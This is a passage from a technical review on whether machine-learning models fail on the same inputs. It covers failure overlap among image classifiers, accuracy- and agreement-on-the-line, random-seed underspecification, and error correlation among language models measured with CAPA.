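A later study, *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation* (Chegini and Feizi, 2023), reported much larger effects of category. It compared the failures of 40 models on ImageNet's validation images, again without a separate shifted set. The models were sorted into four groups by architecture (ResNets, EfficientNets, DenseNets and vision transformers) and four by training method (SwAV, MoCo, DINO and CLIP). Failure overlap was typically above 80% within a group and above 40% among all 40 models.

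Both figures are well above chance. Two unrelated models that each fail on 25% of the images would have an overlap of 14%. At that error rate, an overlap of 40% corresponds to a kappa of 0.43 and an overlap of 80% to a kappa of 0.85. But Chegini and Feizi did not correct for accuracy, and models in one group often have similar accuracies, which alone raises raw overlap. For example, the four SwAV models were each wrong on 55% to 57% of the test images, and unrelated models with those error rates would have an overlap of about 39%.

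The reported overlaps are also hard to reconcile with the accuracies in the same paper. Two failure sets can't overlap by more than the smaller error rate divided by the larger. ResNet-18 failed on 37.6% of the test images and ResNet-152 on 18.4%, so their overlap can be at most 49%. By the same calculation, only four of the fifteen pairs of ResNets could reach 80%, and the best ResNet and the weakest SwAV model could not reach 40%. The figures may be rough averages, but an average above 80% would still be surprising, because two copies of the same ResNet-50 reached only 70% in the data of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues. Models within a group probably do share more failures, but the difference is probably smaller than reported.

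Chegini and Feizi attribute the pattern to shared architecture, but their CLIP group is a reason to doubt this. They list it among the groups with an overlap above 80%, and it contains both ResNets and transformers. Its members share a developer, a training objective and training data. If its overlap really is that high, it supports the view that training matters more than architecture.

They also credit an earlier paper, *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022), with noticing that models of one category fail consistently. Wiles and colleagues used one model to generate many realistic images of a known class and a second to describe the ones that a classifier got wrong. They then used the first model to generate more images from those descriptions, to test whether these caused further errors. The failures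 they found also occurred on real photographs from an image search. They also built large test sets aimed at particular architectures, which would have little point if every architecture failed on the same images. This is at most indirect support for the claim, because test sets designed to defeat a chosen classifier don't measure how much the failures of ordinary models overlap.

### Repairing several models at once

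If models in a group share a weakness, training images that fix it in one model should help the others. Chegini and Feizi tested this for objects on unusual backgrounds, such as a wallet in a jungle. Their method works as follows:

1. Run a model on 30,000 validation images, collect those it gets wrong, and set half of these failures aside for testing.
2. Ask ChatGPT for backgrounds on which each kind of object is uncommon. For a sea lion, its suggestions included deserts and caves.
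3. Have CLIP choose, for each failure in the other half, the suggested background that best matches the picture.
4. Generate new pictures of the object on the backgrounds that CLIP chose most often.
5. Retrain only the model's final layer, on ordinary photographs together with the generated ones.

Accuracy on the held-out failures was zero before the repair, by definition. Afterwards, the six ResNets classified 21% to 28% of them correctly. Repair using pictures generated from the class name alone fixed only 9% to 12%, so specifying the backgrounds accounted for some of the improvement.

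The researchers then generated pictures from the failures of just one model in each group, apparently ResNet-18 for the ResNets. These pictures fixed 19% to 22% of the failures of the other five ResNets, or 74% to 86% of what each had gained from pictures based on its own failures. For the transformers trained with DINO, pictures based on one model's failures worked about as well for the others as pictures based on their own. One set of pictures can therefore serve a whole group, which saves the work of making a new set for every model.

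This does not show that the weakness is specific to the group, because Chegini and Feizi never tried the ResNets' pictures on a model from another group. If those pictures had helped CLIP or an EfficientNet equally, the weakness would be shared by image classifiers in general. Step 3 also makes unusual backgrounds look more common than they are. CLIP had to choose from a list of only uncommon backgrounds, so it assigned one to every failure, including photographs with ordinary settings.

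Retraining also helped less than the number of repaired failures suggests. ResNet-50 was wrong on about 24% of the test images, so fixing 27% of such errors without causing new ones would have raised accuracy by about six percentage points. Accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, which means retraining must have introduced nearly as many errors as it fixed. The claim that more than 21% of errors come from wrong background associations is therefore too strong. The paper's appendix also reports figures below 21% for several models outside the two main groups, including 16% for DenseNet-121 and 13% to 14% for the SwAV models.

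### Backgrounds that are hard for many architectures

*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026; not the Li who led the work on LAION-C) compared 40 classifiers, each from a different architecture family, on images with a controlled shift. Li cut eight kinds of animals and vehicles out of photographs and pasted them onto eight kinds of background. Li split the classifiers into two halves of similar accuracy and used the first half to find the hardest way to assign one background to each kind of object. The hardest assignment included aeroplanes in front of buildings, trucks on the sea and cats on grass.

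Li then tested the second half of the classifiers, which had not been used to choose the pairings of objects and backgrounds, on new photographs with the same pairings. Their average accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% when the same objects and backgrounds were matched at random. These averages cover the 14 classifiers whose scores barely changed when Li pasted objects back onto their original backgrounds, a check that the pasting itself did not cause the drop. All 14 lost accuracy, and including the other six gave almost the same result. No architecture family was in both halves, so the weakness must extend beyond any one family.

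Aeroplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea caused the largest losses, with accuracy on aeroplanes falling by 23 points. When Li removed these two objects and their backgrounds, the remaining loss was about three points.

Accuracy losses here also varied with training data. The 15 classifiers trained only on the usual ImageNet lost 7.2 points on the new photographs, compared with the average over all combinations of object and background, while the five with additional training data lost 4.6. On a further set of photographs, the losses were 7.7 and 3.5 points. However, classifiers with low ImageNet accuracy generally lost the most, and Li did not separate the effect of extra data from that of accuracy. The experiment also did not measure whether the classifiers missed the same images.

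### A direct comparison on separated farmland

Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, checked whether models fail on the same inputs. The models had to assign each pixel in a single aerial image of farmland to one of 16 types of land cover, using measurements of 204 wavelengths of light per pixel. Researchers usually pick the training and test pixels at random, which puts almost half of the test pixels directly beside a training pixel. Faghih and colleagues instead separated the two sets in space. With the same amount of training data, the average score of ten models fell from 0.93 to 0.78. The score is macro-F1, which weights every type of land cover equally and has a maximum of 1. This shift within one scene is mild, but large enough to produce many errors.

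The ten models ranged from a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to convolutional networks and a transformer. Their failures overlapped by 0.47 on average. Among the four most accurate models, which have quite different designs, the overlap was higher, at 0.54. The paper does not correct these figures for accuracy, but chance cannot explain them. Even if every model were wrong on 30% of the pixels, independent errors would give an overlap of only about 0.18, and all ten models would misclassify fewer than one of the 39,191 test pixels. In one training run, all ten misclassified 1,779 pixels, and they misclassified 1,156 of these in each of five runs.

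In 83% of these universal errors on the 1,779 pixels, a model mistook the eighth type of land cover for the fifteenth. The opposite mistake was rare. The two types never lie close enough together for a model to see both in one patch of the image, so the researchers conclude that their spectra are too similar for the models to tell apart. If so, the shared failures come more from the data than from any category of model. The study doesn't show how much more alike the failures of two models in the same category would be, because most of its categories contain only one model.

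### Whether families differ more as images become harder

Most of the recent evidence on large modern classifiers is indirect. Li and colleagues tested 58 models on the six new distortions in LAION-C but calculated error consistency only between models and people, where it reached about 0.4 at most. The models' accuracies on each distortion still give some idea of whether related models have the same weak points. Two DenseNets never differed by more than about two and a half percentage points on any distortion, but two Wide ResNets scored 23% and 45% on images with a checkerboard of light and dark squares. The Wide ResNet that scored 23% was trained with the same older, standard recipe as the DenseNets, and its accuracies across the distortions were closer to theirs than to the other Wide ResNet's. How a network was trained seems to have mattered more here than its architecture family.

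In the most striking case, two BEiT-v2 models scored under 12% on pictures covered with geometric shapes, where guessing would give about 6%. Both did far better on the other distortions, and most modern models scored above 35% on this one. This pattern suggests a weakness in one model family, but it may instead come from how the images were prepared or scored, because the paper's figures for this distortion are inconsistent. One table gives a large transformer's accuracy as 64%, while another lists its accuracy at each strength of the distortion, and those values average about 12%. The BEiT-v2 result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

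Xu and colleagues compared families more systematically, using 31 models and the distorted images from the model-vs-human benchmark. Amounts of blur and noise are not directly comparable in difficulty, so they ranked the distortions by how much they lowered people's accuracy. They used this ranking to form a moderately hard group and a very hard group of images, and discarded images that people could not recognise at all. They measured how closely each model's errors matched people's, as a fraction of how closely people's errors matched one another's.

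Convolutional networks made more human-like errors than transformers on the moderately hard images, but transformers made more human-like errors on the very hard ones. Models trained on both pictures and text, such as CLIP, matched the convolutional networks on the first group and the transformers on the second. (The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract and detailed results support the order given here.) No model came near the level of agreement between people. Anyone claiming that one family "fails like humans" therefore needs to specify how strong the distortion is.

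The researchers also compared models by their agreement scores with people on each distortion, and found that these scores were more alike within a family of models than between families. The effect was about four times as large on the very hard images as on the moderately hard ones. Among the convolutional networks, narrower families such as VGGs and ResNets also formed distinct groups. Narrower families of transformers did not, perhaps because the study had only a few models of each kind.

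Whether a model's errors match people's is a different question from whether two models fail on the same images. Two networks may each have a kappa of 0.2 with people on blurred pictures and yet make largely separate errors. Convolutional networks also lose accuracy quickly on some strong distortions, and since kappa depends on accuracy, this alone could set their scores apart from those of other families. Xu and colleagues leave open whether architecture or training is responsible for the differences between families. Almost all of the convolutional networks and transformers learned from the same ImageNet photographs, so the contrast between those two groups points to architecture or training method. The models that also learned from text differ in their data as well.

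## Why accuracies on old and new data tend to fall on a line

When researchers plot many models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on the original data, the points often lie close to a straight line. Recht and colleagues found this with their re-collected ImageNet test set, for models whose original accuracies ranged from about 21% to 83%. Every model lost accuracy, so the line ran below the diagonal, but a model's original accuracy closely predicted its new accuracy. One leading explanation is that models tend to fail on the same images.

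Miller and colleagues named the pattern accuracy-on-the-line and looked for it across many shifts. For 219 models tested on the re-collected ImageNet images, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the new accuracies (an R² of 0.996). R² was 0.984 for satellite images from later years and 0.990 for fog added to CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Nearest-neighbour methods and other older techniques fell on the same line as deep networks. On a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, changing a model's hyperparameters, stopping its training early or using as little as 1% of the training data moved the model along the line.

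These plots use probit scaling, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fitted a line on this scale for the re-collected ImageNet images, with a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309. ResNet-152's original accuracy of 78.3% becomes 0.78, for which the line predicts 0.43 on the new images, or 66.7%. Its measured accuracy on them was 67.0%.

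### Similar errors as an explanation

In 2019, Mania, Miller and colleagues reported that the share of images on which two ImageNet models are both right or both wrong is about 25 percentage points higher than it would be if their errors were independent. They concluded that researchers can reuse a test set more often than expected before their results become misleading. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), Mania and Sra used the same similarity to explain why accuracies on old and new data tend to fall on a line.

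They measure it with the dominance probability, the share of all inputs that only the less accurate of two models gets right. It is zero when the more accurate model is right on every input the other gets right. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, model A has 80% accuracy, model B has 70%, and B is right on 50 images that A gets wrong, so the dominance probability is 0.05. If the models' errors were independent, it would be 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

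Among 66 ImageNet models, the dominance probability was below 0.09 for every pair and below 0.05 for 76% of pairs. Some pairs would have low values even if their errors were independent. For models with 21% and 83% accuracy, the value would be 0.21 × 0.17, or about 0.04. Low values are more informative for models of similar accuracy, since two models that are each right 76% of the time would have a dominance probability of 0.18 if their errors were independent. Models with a low dominance probability can still fail on different images. If two models with 76% accuracy have a dominance probability of 0.05, each fails alone on 5% of the images and both fail on 19%, which is a failure overlap of 0.66.

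Mania and Sra also assume that the shift is not too large, in a sense that depends on the models. Three models can produce eight patterns of right and wrong answers on an image, such as "only the best model is right". Two of the patterns, all right and all wrong, don't matter here because they affect all three accuracies equally. For each of the other six, let p be the share of original images with that pattern and q the share of new images. The two datasets count as close if

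(1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ ≤ q ≤ (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂.

The δ values limit relative changes, and the ν values allow for small absolute changes. For ImageNet and its re-collected test set, every pattern among the 66 models met the condition with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008. A pattern found on 10% of the original images could therefore appear on 6.4% to 14.6% of the new ones.

An example shows why the two assumptions produce a line. Suppose three models have accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and each better model is right wherever a worse one is. Then all three are right on 60% of the images, only the better two on 10%, only the best on another 10%, and none on the remaining 20%. The first 10% is the accuracy gap between the worst and middle models, and the second is the gap between the middle and best models. If a shift halves both of these groups and each better model is still right wherever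 a worse one is, both gaps halve and the three points still form a line. The points can leave the line only if the shift changes the two groups by different factors, or if a worse model is right on some new images that a better one gets wrong. The closeness assumption limits how much either can happen.

For original accuracies μ₁ ≤ μ₂ ≤ μ₃, draw a line through the points for the worst and best models. Mania and Sra prove that the middle model's vertical distance r from this line satisfies

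r ≤ (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 × 2(μ₃ − μ₂)(μ₂ − μ₁)/(μ₃ − μ₁) + max(ν₁, ν₂) + [1 + max(μ₃ − μ₂, μ₂ − μ₁)/(μ₃ − μ₁)]ν₂.

With the ImageNet values, the three terms are 0.0345, 0.008 and 0.012, so the middle model can be at most about 0.055 off the line. Without either one of the assumptions, it can be much further away:

| Errors of the three models | Size of the shift | Accuracies on new data | Middle model's distance from the line |
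|---|---|---|---|
| Better models right wherever worse ones are | no limit | 0.50, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Independent | within the ImageNet limits | 0.646, 0.573, 0.826 | 0.163 |
| Better models right wherever worse ones are | within the ImageNet limits | any that the limits allow | at most 0.055 |

In the first row, the images that only the better two models get right grow from 10% to 40%, while those that only the best model gets right fall to zero. The models stay in order, but their accuracies no longer fall on a line. In the second row, every pattern changes within the limits. But independent errors make every pattern fairly common, and the permitted changes add up until the middle model is worse than the one that started below it.

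Real models satisfy the first assumption only approximately. If the dominance probability can be as high as 0.05, the limit for the same three accuracies rises from 0.055 to 0.084, according to a numerical search by Mania and Sra. Their bound for a whole set of models is looser still. For perfectly ordered models with accuracies from 21% to 83%, it allows a model to be about 11 percentage points off the best line, whereas the largest distance in the ImageNet data was 4.4 percentage points. The theory therefore explains why the models should lie roughly on a line, but not why the fit is so good.

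The conditions also aren't necessary for the accuracies to fall on a line. For CIFAR-10 and its re-collected test set, δ₂ has to be 1.7 to cover some rare patterns, which makes the guarantee weak, yet the accuracies still form an almost perfect line. Mania and Sra don't explain why models make similar errors. They suggest that a model trained on other data, such as CLIP, might fall off the line because its errors differ from those of earlier models.

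### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Fitting a line through accuracies requires labels for the new data, which are often expensive. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate it without them. They measured agreement, which is the share of inputs on which two networks give the same answer, right or wrong. When accuracies fall on a line, the agreements between pairs of networks usually do too, with almost the same slope and intercept. When accuracies scatter, so do agreements. The researchers call this agreement-on-the-line, and use it as follows:

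1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled original data, and each pair's agreement on both the original and the unlabelled new data.
2. Apply probit scaling and fit a line through the agreements, with slope a and intercept b.
3. Check how well the line fits. If the agreements scatter widely, the accuracies probably do as well.
4. Multiply each network's scaled original accuracy by a, add b, and convert the result back to a percentage.

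On the re-collected ImageNet images, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For ResNet-152, the line gives an accuracy of 68.7%, about two points above its actual accuracy.

A refined version replaces step 4 with a calculation that uses the agreement of each pair of networks. For two networks, the average of their unknown new accuracies should equal their new agreement plus a × (their average original accuracy − their original agreement), all on the probit scale. Each pair gives one equation, so three or more networks give enough to estimate every accuracy. The table shows the average errors of both versions in percentage points.

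| New data | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Error, simple version | Error, refined version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-collected ImageNet (ImageNetV2) | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.263 | 0.226 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| New wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.738 | 0.424 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Whether a trend is straight enough to count as a line is partly a matter of judgement. Miller and colleagues listed the wildlife cameras among the shifts with a linear trend, but drew separate lines for networks pretrained on ImageNet (R² = 0.881) and networks trained from scratch (R² = 0.536). Baek and colleagues classed the same shift as one where the pattern fails.

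The agreement line matched the slope of the accuracy line only for neural networks. When Baek and colleagues added fog to CIFAR-10 images, random forests, nearest-neighbour methods and several other techniques fell on the same accuracy line as the networks. But agreement between pairs of these non-network models followed lines with other slopes. An accuracy line therefore does not guarantee a matching agreement line, and the researchers leave open why networks have one.

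Agreement between two networks falls along the same line as their accuracy, so some of the new errors they make after a shift must differ. If both networks replaced correct answers with the same wrong ones, their accuracy would fall but their agreement would not.

Foundation models, which developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks, often fail this test. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned (briefly trained further) many copies of the same model. They varied the starting weights of the final layer, the order of the training examples or the choice of examples, one at a time. Only random starting weights reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. In the other two cases, the copies kept agreeing on the new data even as they lost accuracy, so they must have shared many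 of their new errors. For CLIP on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the estimates were off by about 15% of the true accuracy with random starting weights, versus 37% and 36% for the other two. The difference was smaller for language models when fine-tuning changed all the weights.

Saxena and colleagues also fine-tuned eleven language models, including versions of GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, to answer questions about a passage. The models had been pretrained on different collections of text, but their accuracies all fell on one line, with a matching line for agreement. The researchers suspect that these collections were more alike than those used for image models. They also found matching lines for simple linear classifiers trained on CLIP's internal features, so the pattern is not limited to full neural networks.

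The method was unreliable for pretrained models without fine-tuning. This is a serious limit for language models, since people mostly use them through prompts. Agreement can still help rank models without a fitted line. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), rankings based on plain agreement had a correlation of 0.979 with the actual rankings on one shifted dataset and 0.926 on another.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

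The line describes a trend across models with very different accuracies. Models with the same original accuracy can still perform differently after a shift, even if they share an architecture and training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the original data but behave differently elsewhere, so that chance determines which one it produces.

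This alternative to the usual account of shortcuts has different implications for shared failures. In the usual account, a shortcut improves accuracy on the original data, so every well-trained model should learn it, and identically trained models should have the same defects. But if the original data don't favour one cue over another, identically trained models may rely on different cues and fail on different inputs.

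D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. The table gives their accuracies on ImageNet, on two of the strongest corruptions from ImageNet-C, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation, in points |
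|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The networks' small differences in original accuracy did not reliably predict which would do better on the corrupted images. This is consistent with Miller and colleagues' lines, because a standard deviation of 2.4 points is large for networks with almost equal original accuracy but barely visible on a plot that spans sixty points.

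On average, two of these networks gave different labels to 24.5% of the ImageNet pictures from the classes that ObjectNet covers, and to 50.9% of the ObjectNet pictures. Changing the seed changes some failures, but many remain. The two networks agreed on 49.1% of the ObjectNet pictures but could both be right on at most 25.9%, so they must have given the same wrong answer on at least 23%. That is at least 31% of the pictures they both got wrong, even though they had more than a hundred classes to choose from. For 30 copies of BiT that started from the same pretrained weights, this minimum is 47%.

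The researchers found a similar spread in a medical model. They trained ten copies to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data. Performance varied more between copies on these pictures than on the original test set, even after allowing for the smaller number of images. Two of the copies had equally reliable confidence scores on all four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their scores differed clearly on the fifth.

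McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found much larger differences in language models. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test pairs, all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then used pairs designed to mislead a model that relies on shared words instead of grammar:

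| Type of sentence pair | Example of a false inference | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | "The doctor visited the lawyer", so "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Passive | "The student was stopped by the doctor", so "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Despite identical training, the best and worst copies have a failure overlap of at most 0.34 on the swapped pairs. On the passive pairs, any two copies have an overlap of at least 0.92, because each is wrong at least 96% of the time. Even without a shift, all 100 copies failed on the same 526 of the 9,815 ordinary test pairs. These pairs account for about a third of each copy's errors, though some of them probably have wrong labels.

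According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work by Juneja and others found that the copies form two groups. Copies in one group use grammar fairly successfully, while those in the other treat a sentence almost as an unordered collection of words. The groups lie in separate basins, regions of weight settings with low training error, with higher-error settings between them. This suggests that chance led each copy to one of two distinct solutions.

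Random seeds don't explain every case of scatter. On the hospital slides, accuracy still varied widely after Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model. Pretraining on ImageNet did not restore the line, and strongly altering the training images at random only reduced the spread. One possible cause is that slides from the same hospital look alike, so the test set contains fewer distinct cases than its size suggests. When the researchers imitated this with CIFAR-10 by replacing distinct pictures with altered copies of a few, repetition in the test set increased the scatter much more than repetition in the training set did.

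### When the trend bends, reverses or hides a failure

Clear lines may be common partly because of how researchers choose test data. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular benchmarks contain no shift that makes a shortcut harmful. If a shortcut still works on the new data, models that rely on it do well on both datasets, and the accuracies still fall on a line.

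*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) studied what can happen when a shortcut stops working. It used handwritten digits whose colour helps predict the label, and weakened this link in the new data. Models that were more accurate on the original data were also more accurate on the new data when few training labels were wrong, but this trend reversed when many were wrong. Choosing the model with the best original accuracy would then have meant choosing one of the worst for the new data. In a comparison on a noisy dataset, the upward trend remained when training stopped before the models had fitted every wrong label.

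A shortcut can also bend the line into a curve. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), the accuracies formed a crescent. Agreement between models formed another crescent above it, so an estimate of accuracy based on agreement would have been too high. Agreement can be most misleading in such cases because models that follow the same shortcut may keep giving the same answers after it stops working.

A close overall fit to the line can hide failures on parts of the new data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, which searches shifted test sets for groups of examples where accuracies don't follow the line. According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models for chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on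 up to 75% of patients at a second hospital, despite high average performance there. Such a search is likely to find some exceptions by chance, but the examples in the selected groups share recognisable features, which makes the result more convincing.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied data pooled from several sources, where the relation between source and label changes at test time. Across five training runs, accuracy on the worst-served group in the original data did not predict worst-group accuracy after the shift, though five runs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The size of the shift was a much better predictor and had a strong linear relation to worst-group accuracy.

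### What a line implies about shared failures

When models' accuracies on old and new data fall on a line, models with the same accuracy on the old data lose similar amounts on the new data. They don't necessarily fail on the same inputs, because a line can also arise when their errors are almost independent.

Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which each of two classes forms a round cloud of points in d-dimensional space, and each classifier separates the clouds with a flat boundary. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their width by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. If a classifier does not depend on that direction, its scaled accuracy after the shift is almost exactly α/γ times its original value. The deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so with many dimensions all such classifiers fall on one line.

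In this example, a classifier's accuracy on the original data depends only on the angle between its boundary and the best possible one. Two classifiers can have boundaries that are off by the same large angle in unrelated directions. Their errors are then nearly independent, yet both classifiers lie on the line.

The example is far simpler than real images, but Miller and colleagues tested a prediction from it on CIFAR-10. The line should weaken if noise changes the shape of the clouds and hold if the noise varies in the same way as the data. R² was 0.44 with ordinary random noise and 0.93 with noise matched to the images' own pattern of variation.

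The low dominance probabilities among ImageNet models are therefore better evidence of shared failures than the line itself, because they come from comparing models' results on each image. They were measured on the original test images, so the same comparison is needed on the new images to see whether the overlap persists after a shift.

A departure from the line can be more informative. Two of the hospital-slide models might both have 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals, while at the new one the first drops to 50% and the second stays at 95%. Their failure overlap there is at most 0.05/0.50, or 0.10, so the second model correctly classifies most of the slides that the first gets wrong.

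## Whether language models share errors across families and developers

Language models from different developers often give the same wrong answers. Models in the same family (a developer's line of related models, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma) tend to share somewhat more errors than unrelated models do. But in comparisons from 2026, some pairs from different developers share at least as many errors as pairs from the same family. Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary tests with no known distribution shift.

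### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim and colleagues compared the wrong answers of every pair of models on two public leaderboards. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, had answers from 349 openly released models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Stanford's HELM leaderboard had answers from 71 models, many of them proprietary, to 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer an average of 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% of the time on HELM. If they had picked at random among the wrong options, they would have agreed 12.7% and 33% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

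Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so the averages don't prove that the models have a common flaw. Differences between pairs are more informative, because all the models on a leaderboard answered the same questions. Two of Meta's Llama models on HELM gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. This was expected, since Meta built one of them, which also handles images, from a closely related text model.

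Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, which made up about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. A match this close suggests an undisclosed common origin or a mistake in the leaderboard's records, though nobody has established either. In any case, models listed under different developers are not necessarily independent.

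### Developer, architecture and accuracy

The researchers fitted a regression to find out which pairs of models agree most. It estimates how the same-wrong-answer rate changes with one characteristic while the others stay the same. The table shows the main results, where "higher accuracy" means one standard deviation above the leaderboard's average.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Two average models from different developers | 0.398 | 0.602 |
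| Same developer | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | not available |
| Higher accuracy of one model | +0.014 | +0.055 |
| Higher accuracy of the other model | +0.013 | +0.054 |
| Further increase if both are more accurate | +0.023 | +0.026 |
| Share of variation explained | 34% | 61% |

On HELM, two models that are both one standard deviation above average in accuracy have a predicted rate 0.135 higher than two models of average accuracy, about six times the effect of a shared developer. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy adds only 0.050, while a shared developer and architecture together add 0.142. A shared developer therefore predicts more among the many open models on Hugging Face than among the models on HELM. Developers of open models often build on one another's releases, so models with the same architecture may also share starting weights, and the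 architecture effect may not come from the network's design.

The last accuracy term depends on the product of the two models' distances from the average, so it also raises the prediction when both models are weak. On Hugging Face, the predicted rate is 0.394 for two models one standard deviation below average, almost the same as for two average models, but 0.376 for a strong model and a weak one. Part of the accuracy effect on Hugging Face is therefore that models of similar ability make similar mistakes.

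The standard errors in the regression are 0.005 or less for both leaderboards. But if the calculation treated pairs that share a model as independent, these errors are too small, and the small developer effect on HELM is the result most likely to lose statistical significance when they are corrected.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with people's. Here a shared developer was associated with only a slight increase in the correlation of the models' errors (0.021, with a standard error of 0.012). The researchers also simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used various language models, about 20% got none, although some of these applicants may have been poor candidates.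 That share rose somewhat when all the firms used one developer's models, and much more when they all used the same model.

### How CAPA compares two models

Goel and colleagues developed CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), a measure that accounts for models' accuracy, which wrong answers they choose, and how confident they are. A language model usually assigns a probability to every option before it chooses one. CAPA uses these probabilities to calculate how often two models would agree if each drew its answer at random according to them.

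For one question, CAPA calculates the agreement between two models as the sum of p₁(o) × p₂(o) over all options o, where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the models give to option o. Suppose one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. A measure based only on their top choices would count this as complete disagreement. CAPA gives an agreement of 0.50, because both models split their probability almost evenly. If the first model had given 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the top choices would match, but the agreement would rise only to 0.51.

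The observed agreement, c_obs, is the average over all questions. The agreement expected by chance depends on m₁ and m₂, the average probability that each model gives to the correct option. With k options per question, it is

c_exp = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) / (k − 1).

The first term is chance agreement on the correct option. The second is chance agreement on a wrong option, with each model's remaining probability spread evenly over the wrong options. CAPA then applies the error consistency formula to observed and expected agreement: (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

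If probabilities are unavailable, the chosen option counts as 1 and the others as 0. With this scoring, the earlier example of models A and B can show how the measure differs from error consistency. The models have accuracies of 80% and 70% on 1,000 items with four possible answers, and both answer 150 of them incorrectly.

| Joint failures with the same wrong answer | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
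| 0 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| 50 (random choice of wrong answer) | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 90 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 150 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

CAPA stays above zero in the top row because the models still answer the same questions correctly more often than independent models would. A moderate value can therefore come from models failing on the same questions, giving the same wrong answers, or both. With only two answer options, CAPA reduces to error consistency.

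Because CAPA uses probabilities, it is also sensitive to confidence. If two identical models give 70% to the correct option and 10% to each of three wrong ones on every question, their observed and expected agreement are both 0.52, so their CAPA is 0. Two identical models that are always certain, and right 70% of the time, would get a CAPA of 1. If stronger models are more certain, CAPA may rise with ability for that reason alone.

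### More capable models err more alike

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard on two collections of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group, so that models derived from the same company's other models would not inflate the result. Average CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups, and this trend also held within individual subjects. Other similarity measures showed the same trend less clearly, so the more accurate models' greater confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

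This agrees with the accuracy effect that Kim and colleagues found, but neither study establishes a cause. CAPA was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues concluded that difficulty was not a major factor. The trend was stronger among models given extra training to follow instructions. Results from a few models with a different architecture, Mamba, suggest that changing the architecture may not be enough to make errors differ.

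Neither measure accounts for the possibility that capable models avoid obvious mistakes and make only the most tempting ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to correct. A later reanalysis, covered in the next section, tests how much of both teams' findings can be explained by differences between questions.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

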